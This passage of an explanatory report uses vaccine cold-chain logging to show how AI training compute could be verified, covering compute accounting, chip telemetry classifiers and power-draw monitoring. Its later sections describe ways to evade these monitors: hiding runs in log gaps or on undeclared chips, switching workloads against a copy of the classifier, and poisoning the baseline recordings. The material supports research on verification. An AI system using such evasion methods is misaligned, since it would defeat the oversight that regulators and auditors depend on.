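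| Calibration laboratory | The sensor's error on the day of the test | Good if it is accredited, but it knows nothing about the shipment |
| Data host | When the readings arrived and whether anyone changed them later | Good only if the shipper cannot alter or delete the host's copy |
| Logistics firm | Who had the goods and when | Poor, because the shipper pays it and the readings may show its mistakes |

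Whether a logger's record is independent also depends on the dispute. If a manufacturer accuses an airline of leaving a pallet in the sun, the record from the manufacturer's logger is independent of the airline, which could not choose the device or edit its data. If a hospital suspects that the manufacturer packed too few gel packs, the same record is not independent, because the logger belongs to the party under suspicion.

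A cloud provider would fill two of these roles in an AI training run. It operates the chips, as a carrier operates the truck, and it would probably keep the usage logs, as a data host does. The developer would be its customer in both roles.

### Rules for electronic records

The Commission expects a distributor to show that a computer system gives accurate and consistent results before using it to store temperature data. Only authorised people may enter or change data. The distributor should check periodically that it can still open stored files, make regular backups, and have a procedure for restoring data after a failure. Anyone who corrects a document should sign and date the change, leave the original legible and, where appropriate, give the reason.

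US law is more explicit about how to preserve originals. Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. It requires an audit trail, a computer-generated log of who created, changed or deleted a record and when. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for as long as the record and let the FDA review it.

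If a warehouse employee changes a reading from 11 °C to 7 °C in a system that meets these rules, an inspector can find both numbers, the employee's name and the time of the change. But the inspector has to check the audit trail, and the trail offers less protection if a database administrator can switch it off or edit the underlying files. An older backup might still contain the original reading. The Commission wants backups in "a separate and secure location", but that location can belong to the same company. None of these rules requires the company to give an outsider a hash of the readings on arrival.

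Pharmaceutical companies often summarise good record-keeping as ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (Pharmaceutical Outsourcing). These principles correspond fairly well to integrity and accuracy at capture. None of them covers independence, and a company could satisfy all five for every reading it has even if half its boxes had no logger.

Anyone who compares a logger's times with the shipping papers also needs to know the time zone of each. Suppose a logger set to Brussels time records an excursion from 14:10 to 14:50, and the airline's papers show that it took over the box in Lisbon at 14:00. The trucking firm still had the box during the excursion, because 14:00 in Lisbon is 15:00 in Brussels, but a reader who missed the time difference would think the airline had let the medicine get warm. An investigator might also consult truck sensors,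 weather stations or shock detectors. Van Asselt and co-authors advise stating how each source produced its data, since some sources do not meet the standards for medicines.

The EU is revising Annex 11 of its manufacturing guide, which covers computer systems in medicine manufacturing. The current version dates from 2011, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025). A manufacturer that ships its own products may well keep logger data in systems it already runs to that standard, although Annex 11 is not a distribution rule. *Annex 11 Draft* (2025) reports that regulators published a draft on 7 July 2025, took comments until 7 October and planned to issue final texts from 2026. The new version will require tighter management of a system over its whole life. In the companion chapter on documentation, the European Commission proposes that records stay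 complete and readable throughout, whether paper, digital or mixed, according to its *Stakeholders consultation EudraLex Volume 4 Good Manufacturing Practice guidelines*. Both revisions were still in progress on 25 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*.

Retention periods for records differ. The Commission requires documents and backups to be kept for the period set by national law, and for at least five years. WHO asks for most downloaded temperature data to be kept for at least three years in a durable form, such as paper, a hard drive or a DVD. Other WHO guidance, which Pharmaceutical Outsourcing quotes, sets the minimum at the product's shelf life plus one year, or whatever national law requires. For a vaccine with a three-year shelf life, the three-year rule would let the company delete the data just as the last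 doses expired. The other WHO guidance would extend this by one year, and the Commission's rule by two.

### A hosted system

Some loggers transmit their readings during the journey. Pfizer shipped its COVID-19 vaccine in insulated boxes with such loggers from Controlant, an Icelandic company. The loggers reported temperature and location to an online platform, so staff could notice a problem while a box was still on its way.

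A hosted system changes who could tamper with the record. With an ordinary logger, the only copy of the readings travels with the goods, and whoever has the box could destroy it. With a hosted system, a driver who smashes the device cannot remove readings it has already sent to the host's server. The host can also record when each reading arrives, so it could notice a batch that came a week late. Some delays are innocent, since a logger without a signal may have to store readings and send them later.

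The shipper remains the host's customer. It may decide who can log in, which temperatures trigger an alarm and how much the recipient sees. Four terms of the contract determine whether the host is a useful witness for anyone else:

- whether the shipper can delete or overwrite readings
- whether the host's own staff can do so without leaving a trace
- whether the recipient can download the full series directly from the host
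- who keeps the data when the contract ends

If the recipient has to ask the shipper for a report, hosting protects the data from the carrier but gives the recipient little protection from the shipper. Direct access would give the recipient a copy that the shipper could not later change.

WHO accepts that a secure online repository may be suitable for storing the data. Under the Commission's outsourcing rules, a distributor that relies on a host would have to audit the host and approve its subcontractors, which could include the cloud company that rents it servers. Van Asselt and colleagues want such audits to routinely examine data integrity and security.

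A drug company can make the departments that do the work responsible for the data about it. Staff at Roche told Pharmaceutical Online that operational departments, such as manufacturing, quality control and the supply chain, own their data, while a central data office sets the standards. People who run a process are well placed to notice a wrong reading, but an embarrassing reading would also reflect badly on them.

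### A buyer's own check

When a UNICEF vaccine shipment arrives, the recipient's staff fill in the Vaccine Arrival Report, so the buyer's side has a record that the manufacturer did not write. If a logger showed an alarm and the manufacturer later claimed it had shown OK, the recipient could produce the report that recorded the alarm.

The manufacturer packs the device, but the buyer also has some control over it. UNICEF's invitations to bid refer to WHO's guidelines, so a manufacturer cannot simply choose the alarm least likely to go off.

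The arrival report is less detailed than a hosted record. The staff can miscopy a symbol, and they cannot tell whether the logger spent the journey next to the vaccine. They also may not be neutral, since a store running out of vaccine has a reason to overlook an alarm and an overstocked store has a reason to exaggerate its importance.

### When the shipper wants the truth

A shipper often has commercial reasons to want an accurate record. If it sells spoiled vaccine, patients may go unprotected and the company may face a recall or a lawsuit. Timestamped readings support a claim for the loss if a carrier caused the damage, and they show which airport or season causes trouble. Errors in either direction cost money, since a logger that reads two degrees too warm can lead a company to destroy good medicine.

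These reasons weaken when the readings point to the shipper's own mistake, such as a badly packed box. They are also weak when the damage would be hard to notice. A vaccine that has lost some strength looks unchanged, and a patient who later falls ill may never connect the illness with the shipment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a borderline excursion affects stock worth €500,000, and that selling it anyway would cost the company €10 million if anyone found out. With a 2% chance of discovery, the expected cost of selling is €200,000, so a company that cared only about money would sell the stock and keep quiet. At 10%, the expected cost is €1 million, and the company would do better to discard the stock. The break-even point is 5%. An arrival report or a recipient's direct access to the data can raise the chance of discovery above 5%, making it cheaper to discard the stock even if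 nobody at the company becomes more honest. A real company would also weigh the harm to patients.

A shipper can avoid an unfavorable record without falsifying anything. It can write a lenient risk assessment to justify sending no logger, put the logger in the coolest part of the load, or choose a device that stores alarms but no readings. The Commission's rules on signed changes and backups would not reveal any of this, because they protect readings that already exist.

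An AI developer has some of the shipper's reasons for keeping accurate records. Its engineers need to know which data and settings produced a checkpoint to repeat a success or trace a fault. The reasons are weaker for facts that matter mainly to outsiders, such as whether a run exceeded a compute limit. A vaccine that gets too warm may lose its value to the manufacturer, but a model trained over the limit works as well as any other and may be worth more.

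## How well does continuous logging work, and how does it fail?

Most published evidence on loggers comes from public vaccine programmes, where health ministries and researchers place the devices and report the results. Commercial shippers have less reason to publish their readings, so these results may not hold for a drug company's air freight.

### Two national programmes under observation

In 2025 Nepal's health ministry and its partners tracked vaccine shipments along seven routes, one per province, from the central store in Kathmandu to local health posts. *Vaccine Cold Chain Performance Across Seven Provinces and Two Seasons in Nepal* (Gautam, Rayamajhi and colleagues, 2026) reports readings from 24 facilities and the roads between them. Two loggers of different models travelled with each shipment and took a reading every 30 minutes. They recorded 18,187 hours of data across winter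 and summer.

The temperature was between 2 and 8 °C for 98.1% of the time in winter and 97.3% in summer, and the mean kinetic temperature stayed within that range on every route. But the loggers recorded 272.5 hours below 2 °C and 155 hours above 8 °C, and a few places accounted for much of that time. On the Koshi route in winter, vaccine spent 38 hours in a cold box at one health centre and was below 2 °C for 34.5 of them. At a health post on the same route in summer, vaccine was in range for only 22 of 71.5 hours, too cold for 40.5 and too warm for 9.

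A high percentage of time in range can also hide one dangerous episode. The Bagmati route had one of the two best winter results, with 99.6% of the time in range, but it had the lowest temperature in the study, −12.1 °C in a provincial cold room. The route was below 2 °C for 3 of its 1,294.5 hours. One of the two vaccines tracked contains an aluminium salt, and a single freeze can ruin it. Gautam and colleagues did no shake tests, so they could not determine whether any vials were damaged.

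The researchers think the most likely cause of freezing in cold boxes is that staff put frozen ice packs against the vials. That cannot explain freezing in cold rooms and refrigerators, and they did not record the condition of the equipment, so the loggers showed where and when the vaccine got cold but not why.

A log can sometimes reassure the recipient of a late shipment. One winter delivery in Madhesh province took more than two days, compared with five and a half hours for the same trip in summer. A recipient who knew only about the delay might have rejected the shipment, but the logger recorded only 2.5 hours above 8 °C.

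The Nepalese figures may make the cold chain look somewhat better than it was. Both loggers on the Karnali route lost their winter data, and the manufacturer could not help recover it. Karnali is one of three mountain routes, and the other two spent more of the winter below 2 °C than routes in the hills or plains, so the missing readings would probably have lowered the average. Staff also knew about the loggers and may have been more careful than usual. The researchers chose most of the sites deliberately, so the results do not describe the whole country.

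An older study, *Temperature integrity and exposure of vaccines to suboptimal temperatures* (Das, Arora and colleagues, 2020), found much worse conditions in India. In 2014–15, the researchers put loggers in 223 refrigerators, cold rooms and other storage devices in Bihar, Gujarat and Kerala. The loggers took a reading every 15 minutes for at least a week, and 213 of the storage devices yielded usable data. These were between 2 and 8 °C for only 60.8% of the time, below 0 °C for 14.8% and above 8 °C for 6.6%.

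Staff at these sites kept their own temperature logbooks, which for the same period showed a temperature outside 2 to 8 °C for only 5.6% of the devices. The researchers did shake tests on a few vials per device and found frozen vaccine at 25 health centres. According to the stores' records, none of the facilities had discarded any vials because of freezing or damage.

### Why a thermometer misses excursions

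Twice-daily checks miss nights and weekends, as they did at the American clinics. If the power fails at 20:00 and returns at midnight, the refrigerator may be back at 5 °C before anyone looks. Kartoglu and Milstien warn that health workers who see a normal reading can then wrongly think the vaccine has been safe all along.

A refrigerator can also look normal during an excursion. *Using Data to Keep Vaccines Cold in Kenya* (Lutukai, Bunde and colleagues, 2019) describes one whose faulty thermostat made the temperature swing between 2 °C and below freezing. It spent 90% of October 2017 below 2 °C, but a nurse who checked it at the warmest point of a swing would have recorded an acceptable 2 °C.

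Timing does not seem to explain all of the difference in India. If every device had been out of range 39.2% of the time, 14 readings at random moments in a week would all have been in range only about once in a thousand cases (0.608¹⁴ ≈ 0.001). Some devices were much worse than others, which makes misses more likely. Even so, 19.7% of the devices reached both extremes, below 0 °C and above 8 °C, while the logbooks showed any deviation for only 5.6%. Some thermometers may have been inaccurate or in a better spot than the logger, and some staff may have written down the number they expected. Supervisors had signed the logbook weekly at only 24.1% of the facilities.

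### Does logging improve storage?

Projects in Tunisia and Kenya measured temperatures before and after health workers began to use continuous readings. Temperatures improved in both countries, but other things changed too.

| Measure | Before | After | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia: freeze alarms per refrigerator per month | 3.9 | 1.2 | Season, training, supervision |
| Tunisia: exposure below 2 °C in transport | 13.8% | 1.7% | Cold boxes, coolant packs, training, season |
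| Kenya: time between 2 and 8 °C | 83.9% | 90.9% | Review teams, repairs, elections, staff |
| Kenya: time too cold | 6.5% | 1.5% (last three months) | The same |
| Kenya: time too warm | 2.9% | 2.3% | The same |

The Tunisian project took place in the Kasserine region, where clinics relied mainly on household refrigerators. Health workers checked thermometers twice a day, as the rules recommended, but still missed frequent and prolonged freezing. Researchers first measured temperatures in 43 refrigerators in January and February 2012 (Lloyd, Lydon and colleagues, 2015, *Reducing the loss of vaccines from accidental freezing in the cold chain*). From March, staff had loggers with visible alarms, written procedures for responding to the alarms, and monthly reports that they discussed with supervisors.

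Some workers learned from the logs that their refrigerator was freezing vaccine and could fix the problem by adjusting the thermostat or leaving room for air to circulate. The logs also helped workers who already knew that a refrigerator was faulty but had been unable to get their supervisors to act.

Alarms fell from about 168 a month in January and February to 58 a month in March and April. Warmer weather may account for part of the improvement, and the project had no comparison region. But March was almost as cold as February, so the season is probably not the whole explanation. The household refrigerators remained a problem, and health centres continued to have freeze alarms.

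The transport figures are much weaker evidence for logging. Lloyd and colleagues sent loggers on 30 journeys, but the second-period result covers only 15 deliveries. The project also replaced picnic boxes with better cold boxes, and ordinary ice packs with packs that freeze at 5 °C and so cannot freeze the vaccine. The new equipment alone could have produced the improvement. Some exposure continued until supervisors corrected workers who were putting the new packs in a freezer.

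Kenya's project separated measurement from action more clearly. The team fitted remote loggers to 59 refrigerators at 36 vaccine stores and health facilities. The loggers sent readings to a server every 10 minutes over the mobile phone network. From July to September 2017, the loggers sent no alarms to staff, and managers could not see the data. In October the team turned on text-message alarms and gave managers access. Nurses, technicians and logistics staff also began reviewing the readings at monthly meetings.

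These meetings brought the people who saw a problem together with those who could pay for a repair. The refrigerator with the faulty thermostat set off 56 freeze alarms in October. Technicians fixed it in November, and in December it was in range 97% of the time.

Lutukai and colleagues say their study cannot separate the effect of the devices from that of the meetings. A national election kept health workers away from their posts during the first period, which may have made the starting figures unusually bad. The election also led to staff changes later, and some of the meetings stopped when funding ran out. The three baseline percentages in the table add up to 93.3%, so the temperature was probably unknown for the remaining 6.7% of the time. Part of the rise in time between 2 and 8 °C could therefore be due to more readings reaching the server.

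The Kenyan project also shows why a count of alarms can mislead. A refrigerator that stays below freezing for a month may set off one alarm, while one that repeatedly crosses the limit sets off dozens. If the count drops from 56 to 1, somebody may have repaired the refrigerator, or it may have stayed below freezing. The full series of temperatures would show which happened. An auditor who received only alerts from an AI data centre would have the same difficulty, because the problem behind a single alert might have lasted a minute or a month.

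### Ways a record can fail

The four tests of a record help sort the failures. Some cases fail more than one test, and the same weakness can result from fraud, carelessness or a broken device.

| Failure | Test it fails | What someone reading the record sees |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits or deletes stored readings | Integrity | A normal record, unless an earlier copy or hash exists |
| Someone acts under a colleague's login | Accuracy at capture | The name of a person who did not make the decision |
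| The sensor is wrong, or is not where the product is | Accuracy at capture | Temperatures that the product did not experience |
| The logger starts late, stops early or loses data | Completeness | A gap, or a record that covers only part of the journey |
| The goods travel outside the monitored channel | Completeness | Nothing |
| The party under suspicion controls the evidence | Independence | A record that nobody else can confirm |

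**Altered and misattributed records.** On 17 January 2025, Hungarian inspectors visited a medicines wholesaler in Budapest. According to *First GDP Non-Compliance Report of 2025* (2025), they found that unauthorised people had used its responsible persons' accounts to make decisions about medicine quality. *The GDP Non-Compliance Reports of 2025* (2026), which quotes the inspectors' findings, adds that one responsible person had given a third party control of a computer, including the login details. Software developers also had poorly restricted access to the live database. The regulator partially suspended the wholesaler's licence.

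The published findings concern who decided that medicines could go into saleable stock, and do not mention altered temperature readings. But the company's systems kept poor records of who did what, so the company would have had trouble proving that nobody had changed any data. A valid digital signature would not have solved the problem with the accounts, because it would have shown only that someone used the responsible person's key. The same applies to an AI developer whose engineers share a key for signing training records.

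*China's practical wisdom* reports that the manufacturer Changsheng changed the batch numbers or production dates of 184 batches of rabies vaccine and made nine batches from expired material. It then destroyed the original production records and created false ones. If the company had been sending the regulator a hash of its records every day, the regulator could have detected the replacement.

**The sensor may not reflect the product's temperature.** The logger's position matters in a refrigerator as well as in a shipping box. *Effectiveness of a web-based education program to improve vaccine storage conditions*, the protocol for a German trial, cites American tests of common household models. Temperatures could vary by ±2.3 °C in a model without a freezer and by ±4.5 °C in one with a separate freezer compartment, depending on how often people opened the door and how full the refrigerator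 was. If the second model averages 5 °C, its vials could be anywhere from 0.5 to 9.5 °C.

Sometimes a logger keeps recording after the vaccine has been moved elsewhere. At some sites in Kenya, staff unplugged a faulty refrigerator and moved its vaccine but left the remote logger in place and did not tell the researchers, so the device kept sending readings from an empty refrigerator. The researchers removed some of the data from nine refrigerators because of such cases or faulty sensors.

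A logger started after loading can miss one of the riskiest parts of the journey. Gautam and colleagues identify loading and unloading as a main source of summer heat exposure in Nepal, because the central and provincial stores had no temperature-controlled loading areas. If the sender had started the logger only after closing the truck doors, the record could have shown a cool journey and left out the time on the warm dock.

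Health workers may also use devices inconsistently. *Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Introduction in South Africa*, an evaluation of a school vaccination campaign, found that staff did not always use freeze indicators and refrigerator loggers as intended.

Missing custody times can make even a complete temperature series hard to interpret. *Assessment of temperatures in the vaccine cold chain in two provinces* (Kitamura, Bouakhasith and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 pilot in Laos in which loggers recorded every two or five minutes. The researchers set the loggers in advance so that health workers could not manipulate them, and did not tell the workers how often the devices took readings. But the forms that travelled with the loggers listed only the dates of arrival and departure, so the researchers had to count both days entirely as transport. If vaccine froze in a district refrigerator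 at 7:00 and left at noon, the freeze would be counted as happening during transport. An AI record could have the same weakness if it measured computing every minute but gave only the date when control of the chips changed hands.

Regulators may act on a lack of evidence alone. In July 2024, Irish inspectors found that a wholesaler was operating outside the terms of its licence, and the medicines were recalled from pharmacies. *The GDP Non-Compliance Reports of 2025* says they were recalled because the supply had not met legal requirements and because nobody could give adequate assurance that the packs had stayed cold on their way to Ireland.

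**Goods outside the monitored channel.** In 2016 Chinese police announced that a former hospital pharmacist and her daughter had been selling poorly stored vaccine for about five years. *Reforms in China's Vaccine Administration* (Tang and Zhang, 2023) says that they bought the vaccine from licensed manufacturers, failed to keep it properly refrigerated, and sold about $88 million worth across 24 provinces and cities. *China detains dozens after sales of poorly stored vaccines* (2016), an Associated Press report carried by Medical Xpress, says that police detained 37 people and that authorities were investigating nine wholesalers.

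A perfect log from the manufacturer's warehouse would not have shown any of this, because the problem began after the vaccine left the official channel. Patients could not easily notice it either. WHO said at the time that such vaccines seldom cause a toxic reaction but may fail to protect children. The AI counterpart is training on undeclared computers.

China's government responded in 2016 by barring wholesalers from selling vaccines that people paid for themselves, which they had been allowed to do since 2005. The new rules required provincial authorities to organise purchases through public trading platforms. Manufacturers had to deliver to county disease-control centres or authorise a company with suitable cold storage and transport to do so. The centres had to make sure their invoices, accounts, stock and payments agreed. A later Vaccine Administration Law added an electronic system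 for tracing vaccines through their whole life.

Comparing quantities can reveal missing goods, which a temperature log cannot do. In the South African campaign, provinces reported using 369,542 single-dose vials but vaccinating 353,564 girls, a difference of almost 16,000. The evaluators took this as a sign of high wastage. Officials could not tell from the count what had happened to the vials, but they knew how many they needed to explain.

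An official test is less useful if the company being tested can influence the sample. This happened with Yanshen, another maker of rabies vaccine. When China's national testing institute compared the samples it had received with stock at the factory, the two differed in potency, and the institute concluded that the company had tampered with the sampling.

Independent sampling can also miss fraud by chance. Tang and Zhang write that the Chinese institute tested only 5 to 10% of batches for potency, and Changsheng's substandard vaccine was not among them. If the institute had picked each batch independently at those rates, there would have been a 39 to 63% chance that it tested none of the nine batches made from expired material.

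Nobody knows how common falsification is, because a successful forgery does not appear in the statistics. European regulators published nine new statements of non-compliance with good distribution practice in 2025 and five in 2024, for all kinds of violations. These numbers depend on how often inspectors visit and what they find. Statements can also disappear from the public database, as the Hungarian one has. The field studies were designed to find temperature problems and could not count skilled forgeries.

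### South Korea's influenza vaccine

In September 2020, a South Korean distributor's trucks recorded temperatures outside the permitted range, but the authorities learned of the problem from outside reports. The government had already published guidelines on storing and transporting vaccines in July, according to Cho's *MFDS-KDCA Establish Guidelines for Vaccine Storage and Transportation Management*.

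Between 10 and 21 September, Sinsung Pharmaceutical supplied 5.39 million doses of influenza vaccine to 11,808 clinics and health centres. On 21 September, authorities received reports of vaccine left on the ground during deliveries, and the government suspended its free vaccination programme. Investigators then examined the trucks' automatic temperature records, taken every 10 or 30 minutes. *KDCA and MFDS Announce Investigation Results on Suspected Influenza Vaccine* (Choi) reports that the temperature left the 2 to 8 °C range on 196 of 391 trips, for an average of 88 minutes. *Half of Sinseong Pharmaceutical Transport Vehicles Fail to Maintain Proper Temperature* (Cho, 2020) reports that the trips involved 186 trucks and that the longest excursion lasted 800 minutes.

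These readings could have passed all four tests and still protected no one, because a record helps only if it reaches somebody who will act on it. The records were also incomplete. In the Honam region, workers unloaded vaccine from a large truck onto an outdoor car park before loading it into smaller trucks, and the trucks' sensors could not measure its temperature while it was on the ground.

Laboratory tests were reassuring. The government tested 2,100 doses from affected or suspect regions, and all of them passed. It also kept eight vaccine products at 25 °C for 24 hours without a loss of quality. It nevertheless decided to recall about 480,000 doses as a precaution:

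- about 270,000 that had been below 0 °C, even briefly, according to the trucks' records
- 170,000 that workers had placed on the ground in Honam
- 30,000 that had no temperature record
- 2,000 that had been out of range for much longer than the others

By then, 554 people had received vaccine from the recalled group. The 30,000 doses without a record may have been good, but the government treated a missing record much like evidence of freezing. This gives a distributor a reason to keep its loggers running, which it would not have if only doses with a bad record were taken off the market.

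South Korea later made recorders compulsory for more products. Seo, in *MFDS*, describes rules from January 2022 that required automatic temperature recorders for transporting all refrigerated and frozen medicines. A manufacturer or importer that broke the rules would lose the right to sell the product for three months after a first violation and six months after a second, and would lose its approval after a third.

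The requirement was hard to apply to insulin, which distributors deliver to many pharmacies for little profit. The Dailypharm commentary *Unresolved insulin cold chain issue* (2022) says that supplies became unstable when rules for biological products took effect in July 2022. Deliveries became less frequent, and pharmacies placed extra orders, fearing shortages. After patients protested, the ministry granted a six-month guidance period for insulin. The commentator complained that officials had not gathered enough data before making the rules and had only started to discuss a public hearing afterwards.

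The ministry relaxed the requirement for insulin and then, in January 2023, for other medicines that can safely spend some time outside the refrigerator. *The legislation of cold chain improvement plan is announced* (Lee, 2023) reports that distributors could transport these without an automatic recorder if the temperature met the permitted conditions at loading and unloading. This is cheaper but relies on spot checks again. If a van got too hot at midday and cooled down before it reached the pharmacy, both readings would look normal.

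## What would a logger in a data centre measure, and who could install it?

The South Korean trucks already had temperature recorders when investigators came looking for evidence. A data centre also already has many instruments. AI chips report their own activity, meters measure electricity use, and cloud providers count chip-hours for billing. An auditor could use these readings or ask to install something new.

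The readiness ratings in this table mostly follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Source of evidence | Who controls it | Who would install it | Works with existing chips? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Cloud provider | Nobody, since they exist | Yes | In use |
| Chip telemetry | Whoever runs the server's software | Nobody for the readings; the chip maker for a protected version | Yes, unprotected | Readings in use; protection needs research |
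| Power meter | The auditor, if the operator cannot reach it | The auditor, with access to the building | Yes | Coarse metering in use; detecting training is at the research stage |
| Network tap | Operator and auditor check each other | The auditor, with the operator's consent | In principle | Ordinary taps in use; a version for AI audits is a draft |
| Signed chip reports | Chip maker designs them, operator holds the chip | Chip maker | Recent chips only | In commercial use; not secure against states |
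| Secure processor beside the chip | Depends on who writes its rules | Chip maker or server builder | Mostly needs new hardware | Needs years of research |

Billing records are the easiest to obtain and already include chip type, chip-hours and network use. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and a developer that owns its chips gets no bill.

### Adding up the compute

An auditor would want to know whether the records account for everything the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the data centre's operator declares what it used the chips for. The auditor checks these declarations and compares the total computation declared with the amount the chips could have performed. If the difference is too small for a forbidden run, none can have taken place on those chips.

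A cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieving 40% of that in practice, performs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), that comes to about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer has promised to declare every run of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a run of exactly that size would take the whole cluster 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. A gap of that length in the log could conceal the whole run. So could 29 gaps of half a day each, or leaving about 3,200 of the chips out of the log for all 90 days.

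A run can stay hidden even when the log has no gaps, because the 40% utilisation figure is an estimate. If engineers secretly raised utilisation to 50%, the same chips would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not show up as idle or missing time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload as an open research problem.

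Chips also repeat some operations during training, because recalculating a result takes less memory than storing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that an operator might therefore declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. At that ratio, a declared run of 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy the example cluster for all 90 days. If the developer only pretended to repeat operations, it would have about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP left over, enough for two undeclared runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each.

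The auditor also needs a list of all the developer's chips before making this calculation. Another 5,000 chips in a building the auditor doesn't know about could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days while the log for the other 20,000 remained complete. Better sensors in the declared buildings would not help. The Chinese vaccine that left the official channel posed the same problem.

Such a list is more feasible for AI chips than for most goods. Chips are physical objects made by a few companies, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction as achievable in the near term.

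A registry would also have to connect records, because a developer can split a run among different owners. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which could appear in the records as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. If the jobs ran at several cloud providers, each provider's log could be accurate without revealing the whole run.

### Telemetry from the chips

Chips made by NVIDIA, the leading supplier, continually report readings such as power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speed and data traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier they built from this data distinguished training from other work, including inference (running a finished model), with 98.2% accuracy. Collecting the readings does not slow the chip measurably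 or expose weights and data.

The method works because training requires extra steps. The chip first calculates the model's output, as in inference, and then works backwards to calculate how to change the weights. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

The classifier's false-positive rate was about 3%. If an auditor checked every 30-second stretch separately, a chip running only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The auditor could raise the alarm threshold or wait for several suspicious stretches in a row, but would then miss more of the short training sessions.

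Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of tricks. In the hardest test, the evader had a copy of the classifier. It ran training while the copy rated training as unlikely, and switched to other work when that rating rose. Tricks of this kind hid up to 94% of the training. After they retrained the classifier on some of these tricks, it detected 43 to 87% of the training hidden by similar ones it had not seen. Training across several chips was much harder to disguise, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it.

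These results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can rely on them to monitor a customer who rents chips but does not control the underlying system. A developer that owns the data centre controls all the software and could replace the readings with fake ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that to prevent this, the hardware would have to protect the readings at the source, sign them on their way to the auditor, and confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

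An outside instrument can help check the readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared a chip's reported power draw with the reading from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. American inspectors similarly placed their own loggers beside the clinics' thermometers.

Counting operations would be more direct. NVIDIA's H100 chip already has counters that do this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because NVIDIA designed them to find faults and software can access them. Leading chip firms could take 18 months to four years to develop a secure counter, which could then take another four years to become common enough to be useful.

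### Power draw

An auditor can clamp a sensor around a power cable and measure the current with a meter that the operator does not control. The chips must draw current to compute, regardless of what their software reports.

An auditor can get the most detail from a sensor on an individual chip's power supply. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) provides 1,610 five-second recordings from an NVIDIA H200, including 680 in which the operator tried to disguise the workload. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that a classifier built on that work identified training with 97% accuracy, even for model families absent from its training data.

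That classifier needs examples of forbidden work. Kimpson tested an alternative in which the auditor records only permitted work, then flags anything that looks different. One H200 alternated between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, sensors on 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights.

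The recordings of permitted work work like a calibration, and a dishonest operator can corrupt them. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of these recordings would exceed it. If slightly more than 5% of them contain training, the threshold rises to the level of training. Adding 18 five-second recordings of training (90 seconds in total) to 340 honest ones made the monitor miss every instance of one kind of hidden training. It still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, so an auditor who tested it only on undisguised training would have thought it was working. WHO's ice bath test has a similar weakness, because it checks a logger at only one temperature.

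In practice, an auditor is more likely to get access to the power supply of a rack or a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a repeating pattern in the power drawn there. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls with each cycle. A meter that takes two readings a second can follow the cycle even when it speeds up or slows down.

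In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small tests, the developer also needed 93 to 267% more compute to get an equally good model this way. Kimpson and colleagues have not tried the method on a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

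Power is much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. The energy per operation depends on the numbers involved, their format, the voltage and where the chip stores the data, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide this way. Leaving aside the energy for cooling and other overheads, the limit is:

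hidden work = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the declared work as a share of the machine's full capacity. A declared operation might use anywhere from r_low to r_high units of energy, and a hidden one uses at least r_hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the declared work takes up half the capacity and each declared operation uses between 0.6 and 1.0 units. The operator secretly runs the declared work at 0.6 units per operation, but the auditor has to accept an energy total based on 1.0. If hidden operations use 0.5 units each, the operator can hide work that takes up 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.6) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 of the machine's capacity.

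Measurements on NVIDIA's A100 chips put the worst case for hidden work at 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. The worst case may not be achievable in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. With the strictest additional checks, which include re-running the declared work under known conditions, the worst case fell to 0.059.

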